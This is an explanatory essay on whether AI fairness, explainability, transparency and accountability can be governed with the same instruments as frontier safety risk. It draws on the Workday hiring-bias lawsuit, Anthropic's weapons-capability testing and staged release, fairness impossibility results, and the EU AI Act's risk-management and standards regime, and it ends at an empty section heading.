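# Can AI transparency, explainability, fairness and accountability be governed with the same instruments as AI safety risks?

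## What does each goal require, and which instruments are available?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments use it to pursue two broad aims. The first is to make systems that affect people's lives, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, transparent, explainable and fair, and to hold someone accountable for mistakes. The second is to prevent severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped to make. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, separated these aims in their declaration. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the declaration located "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI and treated human rights, fairness, accountability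 and privacy as broader impacts. The report itself left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on the frontier. Researchers have split along similar lines into AI ethics and AI safety communities, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) maps the tensions between them.

Whether lawmakers can use the same instruments for both goals depends on what each goal requires, which is easier to see in particular cases.

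### A rejected applicant and a capable model

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs over several years at companies that use Workday's hiring software. He says he was rejected every time (law firm Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). He sued Workday in a federal court in California, which in May 2025 provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. The court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The pool is very large, with about 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's system, according to the company's filings (legal blog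 Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined, though no court has yet found that the software discriminated. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (news site Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

The other case concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published test results for a new general-purpose model. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help" a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with filters that block risky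 requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went to vetted organisations with looser filters. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successor model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In Mobley's case, the alleged harm has already happened to an identifiable person, and the dispute is over what caused it and who is responsible. By contrast, the weapon may never exist, so nobody can identify its victims, and the main evidence of danger comes from the developer's own tests.

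### What the goals ask for

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. It concerns outcomes, and researchers measure it in several conflicting ways. In ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false*, a Workday spokesperson said the company's technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if that is right, Mobley's complaint is about the software's results, and a tool that never sees an applicant's age can still rank older people lower if it relies on something that varies with age, such as a graduation date. Checking for this requires the ages of rejected applicants, which Workday says the data in the lawsuit do not include. Even a good statistical result would not satisfy everyone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes the dominant practice in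 machine learning of calling a system fair once it meets a chosen criterion.

Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output or decision. It is separate from fairness, since Mobley might receive a clear reason that was discriminatory, or a fair rejection with no reason at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats explainability as a condition of procedural justice and notes that different audiences may need different explanations of the same model. A company using a simple model can state the rule or the cut-off score, but for a complex model, analysts estimate afterwards which inputs influenced the result. The policy institute Chatham House warns that such explanations may leave even expert users without the understanding that the law requires. Interpretability, by contrast, is the study of how a model's internal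 workings produce its outputs. Anthropic used work of this kind to check how far it could trust its own safety assessment, but an applicant would learn little from it about why an employer turned them down.

Transparency means making information about an AI system or its developer available to someone outside the developer. Anthropic's system card is one example. Workday disclosed information less willingly in court filings, which state that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and name the features in dispute. People mostly want such information for what they can do with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls transparency a prerequisite of accountability. It adds that knowing developers' safety practices helps a government judge whether it needs new rules and then decide where to send its few enforcers. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), developers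 of AI agents also connect transparency with compliance and mention documents that set out a model's known biases and permitted uses.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for a system's effects, and that others can make that party correct or compensate them. Most writers on AI borrow their account of it from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described a relation between an actor and a forum. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) divides the process into phases: the actor gives information, the forum deliberates, and the forum imposes consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, concludes that too much of today's AI allows for none of these. Transparency supplies only the first phase, so *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) presents transparency and explainability as necessary but insufficient for accountability.

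*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, says an accountability relation must have five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. Mobley's case has a forum in the federal court, a standard in discrimination law, a process, and possible consequences. The actor is in dispute, because Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). A judge has also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock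 Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The weapon case has different weak points. The actor is known, but Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests in-house and judged the results. Outsiders can criticise that judgment, and *Review of the CB Risk Determination* assesses the public evidence for it, but the review has no binding force. Laws can supply that force, and Anthropic has a compliance document for two sets of rules that apply to it: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

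Frontier safety risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of human control. A fairness complaint can rest on a record of past decisions, whereas evidence about frontier risks lags behind the models. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which a government may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting.

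Official lists tend to obscure these differences. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, lists "safe", "accountable and transparent", "explainable and interpretable" and "fair" together as characteristics of trustworthy AI. It notes that accountability and transparency also concern the processes and setting around a system. Both are partly means to other ends, including safety, but some people also value them for their own sake. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), for example, defends accountability both as a way to improve systems and as a good in itself. Because transparency and accountability can serve safety, they are the more likely places to look for shared instruments. It is harder to say how a fair outcome or a personal explanation would help to stop a weapon.

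### Model, system and decision

A rule can apply to a model, a system or a decision. A model is the trained program, which is mostly weights, the numbers set during training. A system is the product someone builds around one or more models, including its instructions, filters, data and settings. A decision is a single outcome for one person, such as one of Mobley's rejections.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a rule about models would treat them as one model, while a rule about systems would treat them as two systems with different risks. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its testing. It tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public will encounter, and it notes which one each test used.

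Hiring involves more layers and more companies. The provider, here Workday, develops and supplies an AI model or system, and the deployer, here each employer, uses it in its own work. Workday's brief names three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them with different training data, that customers enable and configure them themselves, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore judge its role only job by job. It adds that applicants report the same silence or rejection from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, but they show why it matters what the court assesses.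 The applicants' case depends on the court treating millions of decisions as the result of one policy, rather than judging them separately as Workday wants.

A test at one level may reveal little about another. Anthropic ran a standard bias benchmark on its model, but a good score could not show how an employer's screening tool treats people over 40, because that also depends on the settings, the job and who applies. Chatham House points out that a dataset with no evident harmful bias can become unrepresentative when the population changes. Weapons knowledge is easier to look for in the model itself, even though the filters that block it are part of the system. Safety measures can also affect individuals. Anthropic admits that its filters block some harmless requests, and a biologist whose work they interrupt might want an explanation as much as Mobley does.

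Legal terms follow these levels. In the EU's AI Act, a "systemic risk" is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. (Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for effects on jobs and human autonomy.) A "high-risk system" under the Act is one whose use, such as hiring or credit scoring, triggers strict requirements. American legislation often uses the term "consequential decision" for one that affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care or similar goods.

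### The instruments

An instrument is a tool of governance. Seven of them matter most here, and each works on behaviour in its own way.

- A risk assessment obliges a company to look for possible harms before release, while it can still change the design cheaply.
- An audit brings in a checker, from inside or outside the company, and people who expect a check take more care over what they build and record.
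- A disclosure duty puts facts in front of customers, researchers, journalists and officials, who can then press the company to improve.
- An incident report carries news of a failure to an authority, which can warn others before they repeat it.
- A licence makes permission a condition of release or use, so the company must satisfy the authority first.
- Liability makes the party responsible for a harm pay for it, which gives companies a financial reason to prevent it.
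- An individual right, for example to an explanation or a human review, lets the affected person start a correction without waiting for a regulator.

Some of these instruments depend on others. *Just AI Governance* asks companies to log data, model versions, outputs and human decisions. Auditors would have little to examine without these logs, though the paper concedes that they create privacy risks. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) classes liability as the part of accountability that carries legal sanctions. An audit may change nothing if no sanction can follow, and Chatham House quotes the scholar Mona Sloane, who calls such audits "toothless".

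Companies also set rules for themselves. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic vets organisations that want access to Mythos, which resembles licensing except that a company grants the permission instead of a government.

### Three meanings of "the same instrument"

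Someone who proposes to govern bias and weapons risk with the same instrument may mean only the same legal form. For both, a legislature could require a risk assessment before release or a report after every serious incident. *Just AI Governance* lists incident reporting, conformity assessment and impact assessment among the legal supports of just AI, and a statute on dangerous models could use all three. Sharing a legal form is easy because the form does not specify what the company has to look for.

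A bolder proposal is to use the same test or threshold for bias and for safety risks. A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes differ between groups of people, so it needs records of how the system treated them. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had specialists work with the model on a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results can't show whether a system shortlists job applicants fairly. Thresholds cause problems in both fields, for different reasons. Chatham House thinks it is hard to set an enforceable threshold for bias when populations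 keep shifting. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it.

The last possibility is a shared authority, meaning one regulator or court that enforces the rules in both fields. Mobley's case is before a federal judge, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for discrimination at work, has supported him. That agency has no reason to employ people who can evaluate a bacteriophage experiment. Authority and form can also vary independently. Anthropic already uses one compliance document for both Californian and European rules, and a government could assign both fields to a single agency that kept separate specialists and tests for each.

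## Can unfair treatment be managed as a risk?

Lawmakers increasingly treat AI bias as a risk that companies must find and reduce to a tolerable level, much as older laws treat toxic chemicals or faulty lifts. Kaminski (2023) compared laws and proposals in the United States and the EU in *Regulating the Risks of AI* and found them converging on this approach. If the approach suits bias, a government could impose much the same duties on the maker of a hiring tool as on the developer of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

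### How risk regulation works

Risk regulation usually follows four steps. A company or regulator lists the ways a product could hurt someone, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Next it changes the design or limits the use to reduce the likelihood or severity. Finally it accepts the remaining risk, because the product is useful and removing that risk would cost too much or mean giving up the product.

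Mathematically, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose hospitals use a drug pump a million times a year and it gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 uses. If one in ten of those 100 wrong doses causes serious injury, there will be ten injuries a year. An alarm that catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to one, which a regulator might tolerate because the pump helps other patients.

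The EU's AI Act uses this vocabulary, defining risk by probability and severity and requiring the provider of a high-risk system to judge the remaining risk "acceptable". According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a draft European standard applies the same method to health, safety and fundamental rights.

An employer could take the first three steps with a CV-screening tool. It could suspect that the tool ranks older applicants too low, measure how often this happens, and have the tool retrained. The fourth step is more awkward, because the employer would be accepting that some applicants will still be rejected because of their age.

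### The objection from rights

Each person has a right not to be discriminated against. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of age, that applicant has a valid complaint even if the tool has made hiring fairer on average.

Kaminski traces the difficulty to risk analysis's focus on populations. Analysts have often used an average adult white man as their standard person, so policy could overlook anyone who differed from him. When the collective benefits are large, "even immense individual harms may get dismissed". Risk regulation also tends to assume that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it, and it often provides no compensation when the fix fails.

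Smuha and Yeung, two legal scholars who worked with the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, have raised this objection to the AI Act. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, which they wrote with colleagues in 2021, criticized the draft for failing to treat fundamental rights as claims with a special moral and legal status. After the Act passed, they asked in *The European Union's AI Act* what a "risk to fundamental rights" means. Regulators have long experience of risks to health and safety, but it is unclear how a software company should estimate the probability and severity of a rights violation. Severity is especially puzzling, because an employer who discriminates against an applicant violates a right even if the applicant then finds a better job and loses no money.

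Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* contrasts the Act with EU environmental and health rules, which address physical threats that scientists can measure. Leufer and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the rights-based approach of EU data protection law. Kaminski (2026) examines what follows from treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. The process matters a lot to a rejected applicant, including what counted against them and whether anyone would have listened to a correction.

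### Two replies

Defenders of risk regulation can answer that discrimination law also weighs one interest against another. Herbosch (2026) explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that European law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. For example, a court that requires its interpreters to speak fluent German will turn away more migrants than natives, but it has a good reason. American law has a similar defence of "business necessity". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also permits limits on rights if a law provides for them, they are necessary and proportionate, and they leave the essence of the right intact. Rotolo, Ferrigno and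 colleagues (2025) propose to build this balancing into the risk assessment and to let new facts overturn its conclusions.

Discrimination law also relies on statistics, because claimants usually show indirect discrimination by comparing groups. In 1978, US agencies adopted a numerical rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule. But Herbosch finds no clear general threshold for how large a disparity must be, and courts may also have to decide which groups to compare.

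So rights and risks are closer than the objection suggests, but the legal balancing is much stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An employer with a biased tool must show that it could not reasonably have refined the tool further or achieved its aim equally well by less discriminatory means. Neither saving money nor pleasing customers is a sufficient justification, although a cost-benefit analysis would count both. This defence is seldom available for direct discrimination.

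The other reply is that a test before release can protect people who would never have known that they had a claim. Mobley sued only after years of rejections, and many applicants never learn that software ranked them. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski grants that risk regulation seems a good fit for harms that are systemic, hard to trace to a cause, or still in the future. Courts deal poorly with future harm, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of it does not entitle a person to sue for damages. Ebers (2024) also defends risk-based regulation, but argues that important parts of the AI Act depart from it.

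This second reply is convincing as long as risk management adds to the individual's claim rather than replacing it. A hospital may plan for a known rate of infections after surgery and still owe compensation to a patient whose surgeon was negligent. The AI Act leaves discrimination law in force, and Herbosch points out that a provider could comply with the Act and still discriminate unlawfully. The objection is much stronger where a legislature or court lets the risk rules replace the claim. In 2008, for example, the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device blocked an injured patient's claims under state law.

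### Error rates that cannot all match

Anyone willing to manage bias as a risk must still decide what to reduce. Kaminski notes that a regulator can set an acceptable concentration for a pollutant and measure it. But reducing one kind of unfairness can increase another.

Take a landlord who uses software to flag applicants likely to fall behind on the rent, and who refuses everyone it flags. Four quantities describe how the software treats a group:

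- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who really would fall behind.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who really would fall behind.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who would fall behind whom the software fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of reliable tenants whom the software flags by mistake.

In a group of N people, pN would fall behind, and the software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Of all its flags, a share PPV is right and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of reliable tenants whom the landlord refuses. There are (1 − p)N reliable tenants altogether, and dividing by that number gives

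FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. The other three quantities determine the false positive rate. Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, but half of group A would fall behind and only a fifth of group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall behind | 500 | 200 |
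| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable tenants | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged tenants are equally likely to be bad payers in both groups, and the software misses the same share of bad payers in each. Yet a reliable tenant in group A is four times as likely to be refused a home as one in group B.

The landlord could remove the gap in several ways, but each creates another problem. If group A's false positive rate falls to 5% while the PPV stays at 0.8, the software must miss 80% of the bad payers in that group. If it still catches 80% of them, a flag will be right 94% of the time in group A but only 80% in group B, so it will no longer mean the same thing in both groups. The landlord could also raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, but this would wrongly refuse 160 reliable tenants in group B instead of 40, without helping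 anyone in group A. A rule that only required companies to minimise the gap would allow this. Unless the software catches nobody, the false positive rate, the PPV and the share of bad payers caught can all match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the software never flags a reliable tenant.

One such dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, even though it did not use ethnicity as an input. Researchers replied that the program satisfied other measures of fairness, and that no program could satisfy all of them at once. More accurate calculations could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which errors mattered.

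The law can make the choice even harder. The landlord could equalise false positive rates by setting a different cut-off score for each group, but then two people with identical records may get different answers because of their group. Herbosch warns that developers may be unable to avoid both direct and indirect discrimination, since a measure against one can worsen the other. European law permits more "positive action" in favour of disadvantaged groups than US law does, though under strict conditions.

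The base rate can also be biased. If landlords have been quicker to report late payments by group A, some of the difference between the groups comes from the reporting. Whether to correct for this depends on what one thinks equality requires. Kaminski describes a long-running legal disagreement between those who want everyone treated the same and those who think equal treatment can preserve an existing disadvantage.

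If a statute requires "fairness" without choosing a measure, whoever writes the test must settle this disagreement. The AI Act, for instance, specifies no fairness metric. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's phrase "science charade" for policy decisions that experts present as technical ones. An engineer who chooses equal predictive value over equal false positive rates has made such a decision, possibly without noticing.

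### Who decides what is acceptable?

The AI Act's drafters first proposed that providers reduce the remaining risk "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this test unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and looked to reasonableness as a better guide. Herbosch quotes another scholar's remark that the only sure way to stop a data-mining system from discriminating is not to use it. Similarly, the only sure way to prevent misuse of a dangerous model is not to train it. Taken literally, "as far as possible" would therefore prohibit both, so providers need some point at which they can stop reducing risk.

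The final Act lets the provider decide where that point lies. Smuha and Yeung doubt that this is acceptable, because the provider's view may differ sharply from that of the people who would be harmed. They also find the text unclear about risks that neither a design change nor a warning could reduce. A provider might read it as permission to leave such risks out of the assessment, or as a ban on selling the system if those risks are unacceptable.

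Smuha and Yeung cite a study of toy safety by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan as evidence against self-assessment. Manufacturers in the EU certify most toys themselves, while the United States requires independent testing. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU. This suggests that independent testing works better, but recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for unsafe toys. A biased hiring tool would probably be harder to catch than a dangerous toy, because applicants see only that they were rejected, while parents can see a broken part.

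Their objection also applies to Anthropic's judgement of its own weapons tests, because a weapon could harm people who have never used Claude. In both cases the company gains from releasing the product, while other people bear much of the remaining risk. This is a good argument for having a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, although it would need different information in each case.

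### When the probability is unknown

People argue less about what to measure for catastrophes than for unfair treatment, because an attack that kills a million people is a disaster by any standard. They still disagree on some points, such as how much weight to give to harm in the distant future, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe is harder.

If one expert puts the yearly chance of such an AI-assisted attack at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, multiplying by the loss gives 1,000 expected deaths a year on the first estimate and one on the second. A regulator could justify very expensive precautions on the first estimate but hardly any on the second. Ten years without an attack would give the regulator almost no evidence about which estimate is right, because the chance of that is about 99% if the first expert is correct and 99.999% if the second is.

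Small incidents may not help much either. Kaminski explains that complex systems tend to produce many tiny events and a few enormous ones, so the typical event is a poor guide to the worst. Regulators sometimes leave out risks they cannot calculate. Kaminski's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks because it said nobody could quantify the risk.

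The landlord's software is far easier to study. With 500 reliable tenants in group A and 800 in group B, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as wide as 20% against 5%. The measurement is still imperfect, because a landlord never finds out whether the people he refused would have paid. An auditor would have to follow a sample of flagged people whom landlords accepted anyway, or estimate the missing outcomes from other records, which is laborious but possible.

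Frontier developers partly avoid the need for the missing probability by setting thresholds for what a model can do. A capability test does not measure how many people would try to make a weapon or how many would succeed, so developers still have to guess at both when they set a threshold.

A regulator can also act without an estimate. Under the precautionary principle, governments may restrict something before anyone has proved that it causes serious harm. The United States does this for medicines and nuclear reactors, which nobody may market or run until an agency is satisfied that they are safe enough. The agency will also delay some products that would have done no harm, and it must still decide how much proof to demand. In a 2023 article, Kaminski compared AI laws and proposals and found no true licensing regime among them.

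An unknown probability of catastrophe is a worse problem for a regulator than a dispute over how to measure fairness. A legislature can end the practical uncertainty about fairness by choosing a measure for a particular use, such as equal false positive rates in tenant screening. Many people will dislike the choice, but they can see it and campaign against it. If it works badly, people can find this in the records, and those harmed can receive compensation. A legislature cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe by voting, and a regulator who guesses too low may discover the mistake only when the catastrophe happens and it is too late to correct. The fairness dispute is harder to resolve in one respect, because data cannot show which kind of error a society ought to mind most, whereas research may narrow the range of estimates for a catastrophe.

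### Keeping records instead of setting targets

Herbosch proposes that lawmakers avoid some of these choices by adopting narrow procedural safeguards, such as requiring developers to document how a system performs, how they tested it and what they did to improve it. New rules would build on existing law and fill only its gaps. Herbosch calls this approach a Pareto principle for AI, after the observation that a small part of the effort often brings most of the result. On this view, procedural duties burden developers relatively little, while substantive requirements restrict which systems they can build.

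The proposal works fairly well for discrimination. Claimants usually struggle to prove their case because the company has the data and the system is opaque. Under existing European law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must disprove it, and a refusal to disclose information can count against the company. Good records make both rules more useful. To help in a case like Mobley's, the records would have to include the characteristics a court needs to compare, such as age. This creates a privacy problem, and the AI Act allows providers to process sensitive data to correct bias only within limits. Records also don't settle which fairness measure should apply, but a court can at least decide the individual case under established rules for handling the evidence.

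Herbosch believes that the same duties can prepare governments for more advanced AI, and approves of California's frontier law and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to keep regulators informed or retain their test records. Officials would learn far more about a model's dangers from such records than they could on their own, but it is less clear what they should do with the information. Existing law mostly imposes liability after the event, and a claimant must normally show that the developer's fault probably caused the harm. The threat of liability may make developers more careful, but a company could not compensate the victims of a very large attack, and keeping good records does not stop a developer from releasing a model that its tests have shown to be dangerous.

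A documentation duty can therefore serve both goals, but it achieves much more against discrimination, because existing law already defines which conduct is unlawful. For catastrophic risk, a legislature would have to add a rule specifying which test results block a release and who may enforce it. Herbosch hopes to keep such substantive restrictions to a minimum.

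## What happened when one law covered both safety and rights?

The European Union covered both safety and rights in one law, the AI Act of 2024, and modelled it on the product-safety law behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and medical devices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that laws of this type state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to other documents, mostly standards. The manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements, applies the mark and may then sell the product anywhere in the EU. Authorities mostly step in later, if something looks wrong.

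The AI Act kept this procedure and extended it to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A company is supposed to look for risks of discrimination and injury in the same process. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are in a separate chapter with its own timetable.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain (the deployer), which uses it to shortlist cashiers. Hiring appears in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that normally count as high-risk. A provider can avoid the strict rules by concluding that its tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the tool profiles people, as a CV ranker almost certainly does.

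The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Under Article 9, the software company must manage risks for as long as the tool is in use. The company must list foreseeable harms, such as the tool ranking parents returning to work too low, and consider foreseeable misuse, such as a store manager rejecting everyone outside the top twenty without reading their CVs. It should remove each risk through design as far as technically feasible, control what remains, and give the customer the information needed to use the tool safely. Before the sale, it must test the tool against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Because supermarkets hire teenagers, it would also have to consider applicants under 18.

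Article 10 requires training data that suit the place and setting where the tool will be used. The hiring records of German banks, for example, would be a poor match for Spanish cashiers. The company must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, such as the preferences of past managers, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer, here the supermarket. They must state how accurate the tool is, which circumstances could endanger someone's rights and, "when appropriate", how well the tool works for particular groups. A rejected applicant has no right to see these instructions. But the supermarket must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and a later article gives some people a right to an explanation.

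Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, and the supermarket must appoint someone with the competence and authority to do so. That person must be able to override a ranking and must know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The Act also requires a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. This suits machinery better than hiring, because stopping a conveyor belt prevents injuries, while stopping a CV ranker does nothing for applicants it has already placed at the bottom of the list. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty CVs won't see the applicants wrongly ranked below them, so she can't correct those mistakes.

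The last step before sale is the conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets all these requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider does this check itself.

| Step | Who does the work | Who checks it before use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Software company | The company itself |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Software company | The company itself |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Software company | The company itself |
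| Human oversight (Article 14) | Software company designs it, supermarket staffs it | Each checks its own part |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Software company | Nobody outside the company |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers, but not the supermarket | Nobody has to approve it, but an authority receives the results |

Elsewhere the Act provides for outside checks. When AI is part of a medical device, the law on medical devices often requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to inspect such products. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need one. So the EU extended product-safety paperwork to most threats to rights, but kept most independent inspection for physical products. Authorities can still investigate the hiring tool once it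 is on the market, but they first need a reason to suspect a problem.

### The assessment designed for rights

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 draws less on product safety than the other steps do. The deployer does the assessment because harm to rights depends heavily on how and where an organisation uses a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

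The supermarket is therefore exempt. A city council that bought the same tool to hire gardeners would have to describe how and how often it planned to use the tool, which groups the tool might affect, what specific harm they might suffer and who would oversee its use. The council would also have to plan how it would respond to any harm, including how people could complain, and send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The distinction has some basis in law, because fundamental rights bind public bodies more directly than private firms, but it makes less sense to applicants, who face the same software in both cases.

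In November 2026 the European Commission invited comments, until 15 January 2027, on a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. Critics fear that deployers will use a 2026 amendment as a shortcut, because it lets them refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment they may already have done. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society groups, accepts this where the two assessments overlap but points out that data protection assessments tend to concentrate on security. For example, the council could store every CV securely and still rank the applicants unfairly.

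Another Commission method, for EU-funded research, shows how officials might adapt risk analysis to rights. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). A project therefore cannot offset a serious threat of discrimination by protecting privacy well. This partly answers the objection that risk analysis lets large benefits outweigh individual rights, although someone must still decide whether a severe but unlikely violation is acceptable.

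### How a standard can stand in for the law

Phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" are too vague for engineers to work from, so in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write detailed standards for the Act. Experts prepare a draft, national standards bodies collect comments and vote, and the Commission may then publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

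Once the standard is published, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. The provider must still comply with the law, but the presumption "shifts the evidentiary burden", as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) puts it. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by its own methods that it meets the legal requirements, which is slower and less certain. Most companies will probably follow the standard, so whoever writes it will decide much of what the law means in practice. This is especially true for bias, because Article 10 sets out only principles and, as *Standardised bias?* notes, leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

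People who write a standard for lift cables agree on what counts as failure. They can load a cable until it snaps, repeat the test in another laboratory and set the permitted load at a small fraction of the breaking load. The result doesn't depend on which city the lift is in or who is riding in it. A hiring tool, however, may treat two groups alike in one city and differently in another because different people apply, and its makers can dispute whether a given result is a failure.

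As the landlord's software showed, when base rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot have both the same error rates and equally reliable flags for each group. Another measure of fairness requires a tool to recommend the same share of each group. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. If the tool recommends 30 from each, it meets this measure, but at least ten of the people it recommends from the second group are unqualified. Whoever writes a standard would have to decide whether that is a defect.

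*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* notes that European standard-setting typically avoids settling hard questions about values. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which found that no other product standards of this type have to incorporate fundamental rights. It predicts that this will create new difficulties for the organisations that assess conformity, whose experience is with products such as pressure valves.

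### The draft standard for bias

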